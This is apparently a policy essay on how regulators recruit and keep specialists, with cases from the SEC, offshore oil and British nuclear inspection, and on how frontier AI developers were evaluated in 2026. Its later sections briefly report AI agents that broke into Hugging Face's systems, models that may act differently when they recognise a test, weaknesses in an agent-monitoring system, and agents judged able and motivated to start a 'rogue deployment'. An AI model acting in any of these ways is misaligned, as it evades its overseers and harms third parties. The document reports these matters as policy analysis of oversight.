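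Rotation works best when there are many similar places to send people. An inspector who leaves one pressurised water reactor can use most of what she knows at another, and a bank examiner can move from one trading floor to the next. The government engineers at Naval Reactors' laboratories have only two laboratories to move between. But many go on to senior jobs at headquarters, so they have more reason to impress their own employer than the contractor.

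### When there is only one possible employer

None of these studies covered officials who had only one possible employer in their field, so applying the findings to such officials is an inference.

Kempf's evidence of favouritism towards particular banks is the best starting point, because where there is only one firm, every lenient decision favours the possible employer. The official also can't show her skill by being tough on another firm. If we remove the four other employers from the invented example and change nothing else, a rigorous review is worth 2 per cent of £100,000, or £2,000, while a lenient one is worth £12,000.

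The result could go the other way if the firm wanted rigorous people. Suppose it had a 15 per cent chance of hiring an engineer who found a serious flaw, because it would rather learn about flaws from her than from an accident. She would then do better by being rigorous again. This seems more likely for flaws that could ruin the firm than for measures that protect the public at the firm's expense. In Kempf's data, the banks wanted accurate analysts but still hired those who had been lenient towards them.

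De Chiara and Schwarz built their model around a single firm that expects to deal with many regulators over the years. In each period the firm wants to produce something that earns it a gain G. With probability q the product is unsafe and would do damage D, where

D > G > qD

The government should stop an unsafe product but allow production if it has no evidence of danger. An expert at the regulator may find such evidence and can hide it. The firm can promise her a job in return for silence. She can't enforce that promise, but she can see what happened to her predecessors. A patient firm will keep its word, because openly hiring one lenient expert encourages the next to be lenient. Secret bribes can't build this kind of reputation, because later experts don't see them.

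Possible remedies in the model include a bonus for experts who report evidence and a **conditional ban**, under which only experts who reported a danger may later join the firm. The ban removes the reward for silence but still lets some expertise move to the firm. De Chiara and Schwarz find it especially useful when the firm is very patient, because such a firm would offer so much for silence that the government would need to pay enormous bonuses to compete.

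A real regulator would have trouble using this rule. In the model, experts can't invent evidence, but an engineer can nearly always find something to criticise in a complex design, and the rule would give her a reason to exaggerate it. She would also lose her chance of a job at the firm if she honestly concluded that a design was safe. De Chiara and Schwarz warn that where the firm's own conduct affects the danger, the firm might spend too little on safety so that it could hire more experts. A milder version might be more practical. A regulator could bar officials who had approved a major design from joining the firm for several years, and let those who had worked on other matters join sooner.

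With only one firm, it is easier for anyone to keep a public list of the officials it hires and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who stayed. Monopsony theory also suggests that a single employer has less need to pay well, so the reward for leniency may be smaller than it was on Wall Street. Brezis and Cariolle found that among the 20 biggest diversified American banks, the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most valuable connections and influence. A sole firm would have no rivals for such people and could hire them for less.

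The firm could also do more harm to people it disliked. An analyst who annoys one bank can apply to another, but a specialist who annoys the only firm in her field has to stay at the regulator or change careers. A complete ban on joining the firm would leave her with the same choice, so a regulator that imposes one has to offer a career worth staying for.

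## Can public pay and training hold specialists?

How long a regulator needs its specialists to stay depends on how long they take to train. Suppose it hires h people a year, each stays T years, and each needs t years of training before working without supervision. Once the numbers settle, it has

competent staff = h × (T − t)

Suppose a regulator hires 10 people a year and trains each for two years. If they stay four years, it has 20 competent staff. If they stay three years, it has 10. The average stay falls by only a quarter, but the number of competent staff halves because training still takes two years. To get back to 20, the regulator would have to hire 20 people a year and pay 60 people, most of them trainees, instead of 40.

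The formula assumes that everyone stays for the same length of time. If the same share of staff leaves each year regardless of experience, a few people stay for a very long time and the loss is smaller. The regulator then has about 24 competent staff when the average stay is four years, and 15 when it is three.

Regulators usually try to keep specialists longer by raising their pay. They can also hire people who already know the work and need less training. Cutting training by a year helps as much as keeping someone for an extra year.

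### The Securities and Exchange Commission

In 1989 Congress let several American bank regulators set their own pay so that they could compete for staff. The SEC stayed on the general federal scale. By 2001 SEC officials said their staff earned 18 to 39 per cent less than people in similar jobs at the other financial regulators, and often 50 per cent less than in the private sector. According to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2001), about a third of the staff had left in three years. Turnover among attorneys, accountants and examiners averaged 15 per cent in 2000, and 280 posts were vacant in 2001.

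Congress freed the SEC from the federal pay scale in December 2001, and higher pay began in May 2002. Hillman (2003), testifying for the GAO in *Securities and Exchange Commission*, put turnover in the three professions at 9 per cent in 2001, 6 per cent in 2002 and about 4 per cent in 2003 up to July. The SEC's chairman gave lower figures of 8 per cent for 2001 and 1.5 per cent for 2003, according to Government Executive's *Chairman says filling vacant SEC jobs has been difficult* (2004).

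More than half of the GAO's fall came before anyone received the higher pay. Some staff may have stayed because they expected it, since both houses of Congress had passed bills by June 2001. But the economy had also weakened, which Hillman warned might explain part of the fall.

A later boom offers a better test. In 2022, when many Americans were changing jobs, the SEC's attrition rate rose to 6.4 per cent, from 3.8 per cent in 2020. Among attorneys it was 8.4 per cent, according to The Block's *Government report* (2022). That was still far below the 15 per cent of 2000, when work elsewhere was also easy to find. Much else had changed in two decades, but the comparison suggests that higher pay had a lasting effect. It did less to retain the most senior officers, 20.8 per cent of whom left in 2022.

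Higher pay did not fill vacancies quickly. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress gave the SEC money for hundreds of new posts. Over six months the agency filled only 42 per cent of 782 open positions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Slow to Fill Job Openings, GAO Finds*. A senior accountant at the SEC could earn more than $186,000, but the scandals had also led to stricter disclosure rules, so companies wanted accountants too. A regulator often needs to expand when the firms it regulates are also hiring.

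Good pay also cannot protect a regulator from job cuts by its own government. PYMNTS's *SEC Staffing Levels Dip 18% Under Trump* attributes the recent loss of nearly a fifth of the SEC's staff to attrition and the White House's job cuts. This happened even though the SEC is funded by industry fees instead of taxes, as Gillison notes.

### Offshore oil and gas

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. The Department of the Interior, which oversees drilling on federal land and in federal waters, then needed more petroleum engineers. GAO (2014) found a wide and growing gap between what industry and the government paid them. In North Dakota, managers at the department's onshore bureau said oil companies paid new engineers at least twice what the bureau paid engineers in mid-career. An applicant for an inspector's job could earn 60 to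 70 per cent more in industry.

Congress raised base pay by 25 per cent for offshore engineers, geologists and geophysicists in the Gulf from April 2012. The net gain was less than 25 per cent because the rise replaced a supplement for local living costs. Staff at one Texas office gained nothing because their supplement was already higher.

The number of offshore petroleum engineers rose from about 153 in 2010 to 178 in 2012. The onshore bureau, which did not yet have the special pay rates, fell from 79 to 69 and lost 21.7 per cent of its petroleum engineers in 2012 alone. The offshore loss rate was below the 9.1 per cent average for all federal jobs. Special pay may not explain the difference, because the higher rates covered only the last months of the period and the government had also created new offshore posts after the accident.

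By 2015 engineers and other key staff in 11 states could receive up to 35 per cent above basic pay. Officials said they were filling vacancies, but oil companies had cut back hiring by then. GAO's *Oil and Gas Oversight* (2016) criticised the department for never checking whether the special rates worked.

The GAO therefore built a statistical model from the records of about 29,000 federal employees in the same kinds of job. Each additional $1,000 of pay was associated with about 2 per cent lower odds of leaving. Employees were also more likely to leave when energy share prices were rising. Where one firm employs nearly all the specialists, an increase in its hiring could draw staff from the regulator in the same way as an oil boom.

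If 10 per cent of the onshore engineers resigned in a year, roughly the 2012 figure, the GAO's estimate implies that a $20,000 pay rise would cut the odds of resigning by a third and bring resignations down to about 7 per cent. Because retirements and other departures would continue, total attrition would fall only from about 22 to 19 per cent, and the average stay would lengthen from 4.6 years to 5.4. This gain is useful but modest, and the calculation assumes that higher pay caused people to stay.

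From 2013, the department also required onshore inspectors who resigned within two years of certification to repay the cost of their training, about $48,000. A rival employer can pay this for them, but the department still recovers some of the money.

### British nuclear inspectors

Britain has repeatedly raised nuclear inspectors' pay after staff shortages. The government added £4,000 to the salary scales for new inspectors from April 1986 and agreed another £5,000 from September 1987, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament. The target at the time was 120 inspectors by April 1988 (Hansard, 1987). By March 1993 the inspectorate had 172, close to a new target of 179 (Hansard, 1993).

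The improvement did not last. A review in 2006 found a pay gap of 10 to 12 per cent, and by 2007 the inspectorate was 35 inspectors short, according to *Pay crisis threatens nuclear fallout* by Prospect, the inspectors' trade union. The inspectorate was already keeping some people on past 60.

In December 2008 a review led by Tim Stone, a government energy adviser, compared the inspectorate's staff with the work that new power stations would bring. The inspectorate had 169 trained inspectors and needed 228. Stone recommended offering recruits 25 per cent more pay and giving existing staff a rise, according to Personnel Today's *25% pay increase needed to meet nuclear safety watchdog recruitment target*. Meanwhile, the inspectorate hired temporary staff and relied on the French and American regulators for some of the work. A regulator can borrow expertise this way only if another country regulates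 the same technology.

Prospect's *Nuclear inspectors welcome call for pay boost* adds that 50 inspectors were due to retire within five years. To replace them and reach Stone's figure, the inspectorate needed about 109 recruits, nearly two-thirds of the number of inspectors it already had.

By 2011 the UK nuclear inspectorate had about 220 technical staff, but 60 per cent of them were over 57. Three years later a senior official said the regulator was "running just to stand still" despite a "massive" recruitment programme (Leftly, *The reactors are coming but the nuclear inspectors are going*). In April 2014 the inspectorate's successor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), became a separate public body with more freedom over pay. The UK government's impact assessment expected higher salaries, funded by the nuclear industry, to help fill vacancies.

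In February 2016 the ONR said its technical team was fully staffed, with 362 people (ONR 2016). It was answering press reports of a shortage, so it had reason to sound confident, and "technical staff" may include more jobs than Stone's "trained inspectors". But the growth is so large that a difference in definition probably doesn't explain all of it. Pay was probably one of several causes, since the ONR also recruited hard for years and could charge operators for the staff it hired.

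The inspectors' ages point to a limit on what pay can do. A generous salary can attract an engineer of 55 who needs little training (a short t in the formula), but she may retire before she is 65 (a short T).

Special pay can also be hard to withdraw. ONR considered letting an allowance for cyber security inspectors lapse when its term ended in March 2023. It decided against this because it expected the earlier recruitment and retention problems to return, and other employers still wanted the same people.

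### Training that does not depend on the firm

A regulator that recruits only from industry gets people the firm has trained in its own way of thinking. Training its own specialists takes longer but lets it choose from a wider pool of recruits. The NRC can do this for commercial reactors because it owns simulators. At its training centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee, new inspectors work in full-size copies of reactor control rooms. They can practise accidents that could not be staged at a working plant, and learn what the operators should see on their instruments.

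NRC trainees study the type of reactor they will inspect, accompany experienced inspectors and appear before an examining board. A new inspector typically needs up to two years to qualify fully. If qualifying takes about two years, an inspector who leaves after four has given the agency only two years of fully qualified work. Graduates can enter through the Nuclear Regulator Apprenticeship Network, a two-year scheme that the NRC started in 2020, and work in several parts of the agency before taking a permanent post.

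Training schemes need steady hiring. During the 2010s, utilities dropped most of their plans for new reactors, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shrank from roughly 4,000 staff to fewer than 3,000. When a regulator stops recruiting beginners for several years, it later has too few mid-career staff, and it cannot quickly make up the shortage by raising starting pay.

The Interior Department had a good training scheme for inspectors in one bureau and a poor one in another. Its onshore inspectors had to pass a certification programme that combined classroom teaching, supervised work and an examination. Offshore inspectors, who have to reach more complex equipment by boat or helicopter, had no such programme. In 2010 almost half of those who answered an official survey said they had not received enough training. The offshore safety bureau later dropped plans for a dedicated training building,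 and in 2016 it still had no certification programme. It had six full-time training staff, while the onshore bureau had 59.

The onshore bureau said that recruiting, training and certifying a beginner took 12 to 18 months, which is short enough to be worthwhile if the inspector stays four years. But the certificate shows that an inspector can check a well against the rules, which is easier than judging a new design. To get staff who can judge new designs, a regulator would have to train people for longer or hire them with experience.

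### The pay gap in AI

AI regulators face a much larger gap. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests the most capable AI models, pays its technical staff a civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance". An advert for a security researcher, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, gives these annual figures:

| Level | Base salary | Technical talent allowance | Total |
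| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance is more than half of the pay. It lets the government offer far more than its normal scale without raising every other official's salary. The institute also pays 28.97 per cent of base salary, which excludes the allowance, into a pension. At level 7, this contribution is nearly £20,000 a year.

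The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, has hired many of its technology specialists as contract staff. Their basic pay starts at roughly €4,000 a month, and they pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax. For the much more senior post of lead scientific adviser, the office advertised about €13,500 to €15,000 a month. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of a federal standards agency, and most federal salaries were legally capped at $195,200 in 2025, including the supplement for local costs. At recent exchange rates, pay at all three bodies therefore usually tops out at around $200,000 a year.

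In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs in San Francisco with salaries above $300,000, excluding shares. Shares can be worth more than the salary. OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to press reports of figures it gave investors. That average, which excludes salary, is seven to eight times the top salary at AISI. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

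The OpenAI average includes people whom no regulator would want to hire, and a few very large awards may raise it well above what a typical engineer receives. Shares in a private company are also worth their stated value only if somebody buys them. But even a quarter of the average would be nearly twice AISI's top salary.

The earlier cases are a poor guide to a pay gap of more than $1 million. Private employers often paid about twice as much as the SEC and the Interior Department, and governments closed only part of the difference. The GAO's figure of 2 per cent per $1,000 can't reliably be extrapolated to a gap this large. No likely public salary would match the developers' offers, so a regulator has to find people who will accept much less.

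An AI regulator may not need very many specialists. Suppose it wants 100 competent ones and recruits people who need only six months to learn its work. It must hire 50 a year if they stay two and a half years, but only about 33 if they stay a year longer. The developers employ thousands of people, but a regulator that had to find 50 good ones every year could soon run out of those willing to take the pay cut.

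### What else holds people

Shares can also help a regulator. An engineer who has already sold several million dollars' worth can care less about salary, while one whose shares have yet to vest would give up more by leaving. The same specialist may therefore be nearly impossible to recruit one year and quite easy to recruit three years later. A regulator could keep in touch with specialists and make its offer once their shares have vested. Employees of a privately held company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it, which makes it harder to require new officials to get rid of their holdings.

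AISI recruits mainly on the importance of the work and on access. A June 2026 advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, offers applicants direct lines to the prime minister's office and work with the leading developers. This probably appeals most to people who already worry about AI, who are also the least likely to compare salaries. Recruiting this way costs little, but the institute has to keep its promise. A researcher who joins to examine the newest models but spends her time writing briefings has lost the main reason for accepting lower pay.

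Staff at the SEC gave pay as their main reason for leaving, but 57 per cent of those who had left also cited poor prospects of promotion. Many experienced lawyers had reached a grade where they could be promoted only by becoming managers or trial attorneys. Engineers and inspectors at the Interior Department described a similar problem. A regulator can fix this by creating senior specialist posts that don't involve managing people, as AISI's seven-level scale might allow.

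Management matters too, because freedom to pay individuals more is of little use if staff do not trust the people who decide. In GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004), staff who had joined the SEC before the pay rise were much happier with their pay, but less happy with their supervisors and with how managers told them about decisions. They also had a low opinion of the new appraisal system, which helped to decide their rises. According to Ruiz (2008), the SEC's executive director, an arbitrator found in 2007 that the first round of merit pay had unintentionally disadvantaged older staff and some black employees.

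A regulator can improve its **speed of hiring** without matching anybody's salary. In 2012 and 2013 the offshore bureaus took an average of 197 days to hire a petroleum engineer, against a federal target of 80, and good applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. AI developers can make an offer within weeks. Security checks may add to the delay or rule people out. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, but some of its jobs require a clearance that usually requires two years' residence in Britain, and the highest clearance usually requires ten.

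Research on the revolving door suggests that the prospect of a better job afterwards also helps recruitment. A researcher may accept £105,000 for two years if she expects the experience to make her more valuable to a developer. Short stays are workable when recruits need little training, so an AI regulator could tolerate more turnover than a nuclear one. But it would then depend on constantly recruiting from the developers, and many of those recruits would hope to go back.

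Long stays create a different problem in a field that changes quickly. Suppose a regulator hires 10 people a year, trains each for two years and keeps each for six years in total, so that it has 40 competent staff at any time. If their knowledge stays current for only two years after training, 20 of those 40 are out of date. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly that agencies cannot gather the detailed, shifting knowledge they would need to write good rules for AI, and that courts should rely on general laws instead. But a regulator can keep some of that knowledge current if its specialists spend part of each year on research or on testing new models, which would also give them a reason to stay.

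## Who checks frontier AI developers in 2026

No government licenses frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, the way the FAA certifies airliners. The companies that build them decide when a model is safe enough to release. Government institutes, nonprofit research groups and at least one consulting firm check parts of the companies' work, mostly on terms the companies accepted voluntarily.

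OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete to build frontier models, so no single firm employs nearly all the experts. A researcher who quarrels with one developer can apply to another, and an evaluator who works with several can compare them. But together the developers employ most of the people who have trained a frontier model, and each keeps its methods secret from the others and the public.

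Each of the four views on where a regulator should get its expertise is in use in some form. The developers' own staff make most of the safety findings. Britain and the United States have institutes with their own specialists, and nonprofits examine the developers from outside. The European Union has a rule that officials can apply by counting computer operations.

Employees of frontier AI companies face fewer constraints than their counterparts in aviation. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-page White House accord in which the companies promised, among other things, to work with independent evaluators. Reuters noted that the accord did not specify how the evaluations should work. If a company breaks its promises, the government has no certificate to withhold, as the FAA would have in aviation.

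### Three government bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the largest attempt to give a government its own AI specialists. It tests models before and after release and advises ministers. It reports funding of £66 million a year, and in 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. But it is not a regulator, and it gets access to models through agreements with the companies. No law requires a developer to give it a model or to delay a release because of what it finds.

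The American body began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and more recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models and develops voluntary standards, and it too relies on the developers' consent.

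CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). At salaries near the federal ceiling of about $200,000, that would pay for only about 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House or the industry could now soften the findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

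The director of Naval Reactors serves an eight-year term, which gives that office some protection against political pressure. The American AI centre, by contrast, has lost two directors in 2026.

The EU AI Office has much stronger legal powers. It is part of the European Commission, which funds it. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, only some of them technical specialists. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

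Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act encourages large developers to use outside evaluators but does not require them to, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

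An official can check the number of operations without knowing what the model can do, but judging the developer's risk assessment is much harder. The AI Office can force a company to hand over evidence that the British institute can only request, but it still needs staff who can judge its quality.

### Directors, advisers and former employers

In April 2026 the American centre hired the AI researcher Collin Burns as its director, then removed him within days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as the centre's acting director.

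If the government worried that Burns would favour Anthropic, it could have used a milder remedy, the usual one-year recusal from a former employer's business. He could still have worked on OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

A government that refused to hire anyone who had worked at a developer would also have few candidates. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government. He told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. Britain's institute has accepted such ties, hiring its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI.

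Officials also go to work for the developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year and said he would give the money to charity. The committee that advises on former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office.

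None of these moves shows that anyone went easy on a developer. An official may favour the company she hopes to join, as some credit rating analysts did. But as long as developers compete, she may also impress one company by finding a serious flaw in another's model, though there are only a handful of developers.

### Anthropic's three tiers of access

Most outside evaluators have worked with a developer for a few days or weeks before a release. They send a model questions or tasks over the internet and record what it does. This can show what the model can do, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently from usual. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to evaluate them.

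An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access close to an employee's. They can ask how staff trained a model and look at records of ordinary use as well as test results. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting evaluators on these terms.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. The evaluators should understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, own no shares in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

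Reuters described three tiers of access that Anthropic was developing in October 2026:

| Tier | What evaluators can see | Whether they can publish | Who was in it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Material for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Yes, with redactions they can publicly dispute | Nobody named |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee can see | Much as in tier 2 | METR |

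SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced models and investigates how developers manage them.

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The architecture could matter for safety, for example if it affects how much of the model's reasoning people can read.

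Anthropic cannot veto what METR concludes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can tell the public that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic has compared the scheme to resident examiners at large banks. The working conditions are similar, but an examiner's agency has a legal right to be in the bank and can order the bank to change. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. It can publish an unwelcome conclusion, but Anthropic decides how to respond.

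### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it free access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which they meter use. In its disclosure for one evaluation, METR acknowledged that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some people working on the evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees.

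METR can afford to turn down a developer's money. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That is seven times what the American government gives its own centre in a year, although donors may pay over a longer period. The money gives METR some of the independence that an outside body needs, but only a developer can give it access to an unreleased model.

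In September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as the first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, while nonprofits use their own funds.

Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, announced in December 2025, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. A finding that Claude, Anthropic's model, was unsafe could drive away some of the customers Accenture is trying to win. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not mention this possible conflict of interest. In an open letter, evaluators argued that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should be embedded there.

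Financial auditors once had the same problem. In 2000, Enron's auditor earned more from selling the company other services than from checking its accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. No such rule applies to AI evaluators, and Anthropic itself chose Accenture. Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage and carry more limited access and publication rights, so Accenture's first published findings will be better evidence of whether it is independent than its contract is.

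### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI tried a tighter form of embedding from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, sent one researcher each. OpenAI let the two researchers see internal code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff. Someone accompanied the researchers whenever they were on site, and they used company devices that never left the building.

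The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI says it has since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two nonprofits had no independent right to disclose any redactions. The nonprofits said they expected more transparency in future.

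A reader of that summary cannot tell whether it leaves out something important. METR's later terms at Anthropic are better in this respect, because METR can at least say that something is missing. In September OpenAI said that developers and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and that evaluators should control their own findings and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest.

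### The argument over publication

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. A contract that Reuters saw could stop an evaluator from publishing a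 company's confidential information without the company's consent.

The companies fear that embedded evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. The fear is reasonable because the same few organisations work with several developers, and holding those developers' secrets makes them a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

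To prevent leaks, the negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time. An observer in the room would make it harder for employees to speak candidly. Evaluators limited to one developer couldn't compare it with others, which would remove one of the main advantages of having several developers.

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how the terms of access can shape a report. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI finding out what had happened, but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

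OpenAI redacted information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. A body with a legal right to investigate would have less reason to worry about that.

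A simpler problem with pre-release tests is that evaluators don't have enough time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its model Astra before its public release, but SecureBio got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. By comparison, certifying the 737 MAX took about five years. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work, and it could say so publicly because the standard calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions.

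Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how thorough they must be. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter in which evaluators ask for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### What METR's reviews found

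METR's published reviews of Anthropic's safety claims are the best evidence of whether an evaluator can disagree with a company it depends on for access.

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, meaning harm that a model might do by working against the people who use it. The company gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, interviews with key employees and written answers to questions. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. For that review, it saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

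The next review was more critical. Anthropic had argued in a February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though it did not find that the risk was high. Anthropic still gave METR more access later in the year.

METR could also compare developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and gave it information about how they used them. METR concluded that the AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which its *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important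 to its conclusions, except where the risk report noted it.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR had 10 business days to test the model remotely. It used five tasks to examine whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research, or would with this model. METR (2026) stated that it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own safety policy, or to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, such as following the goals and limits its developers intended. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

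The deepest review came out on 5 November 2026. METR had spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed came from using AI. METR saw internal data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the review began well before the embedded evaluator scheme and was separate from it.

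METR used Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. It compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before:

speed-up = growth rate since October 2025 ÷ earlier growth rate ≈ 1.9

At this rate, the models made about as much progress in one year as they had previously made in two. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR's overall estimate was a speed-up of about two times, but it thought it might be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

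METR also estimated that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI in research, though it was very unsure of this figure. If Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have reached only about 1.2 times its original pace without AI.

The index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks whose results are easy to check. Growth may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had changed its mind several times about possible obstacles and was not confident in this conclusion.

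Two details suggest that METR did more than repeat what the company told it. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered quickly and were estimating their own productivity, not the speed of the whole company. METR's own estimate of the speed-up was also higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published, because it included unreleased models, which an outsider could not have tested. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both numbers.

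Of the three levels of competence, METR had the first, asking its own questions, and much of the second, checking the answers. It could reproduce some results, the third level, because testing a model costs little compared with building one. It couldn't reproduce the training of a frontier model or compile its own history of Anthropic's progress, so METR's main estimate still rests on the company's records.

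### What readers could not check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and it includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

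According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot and made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

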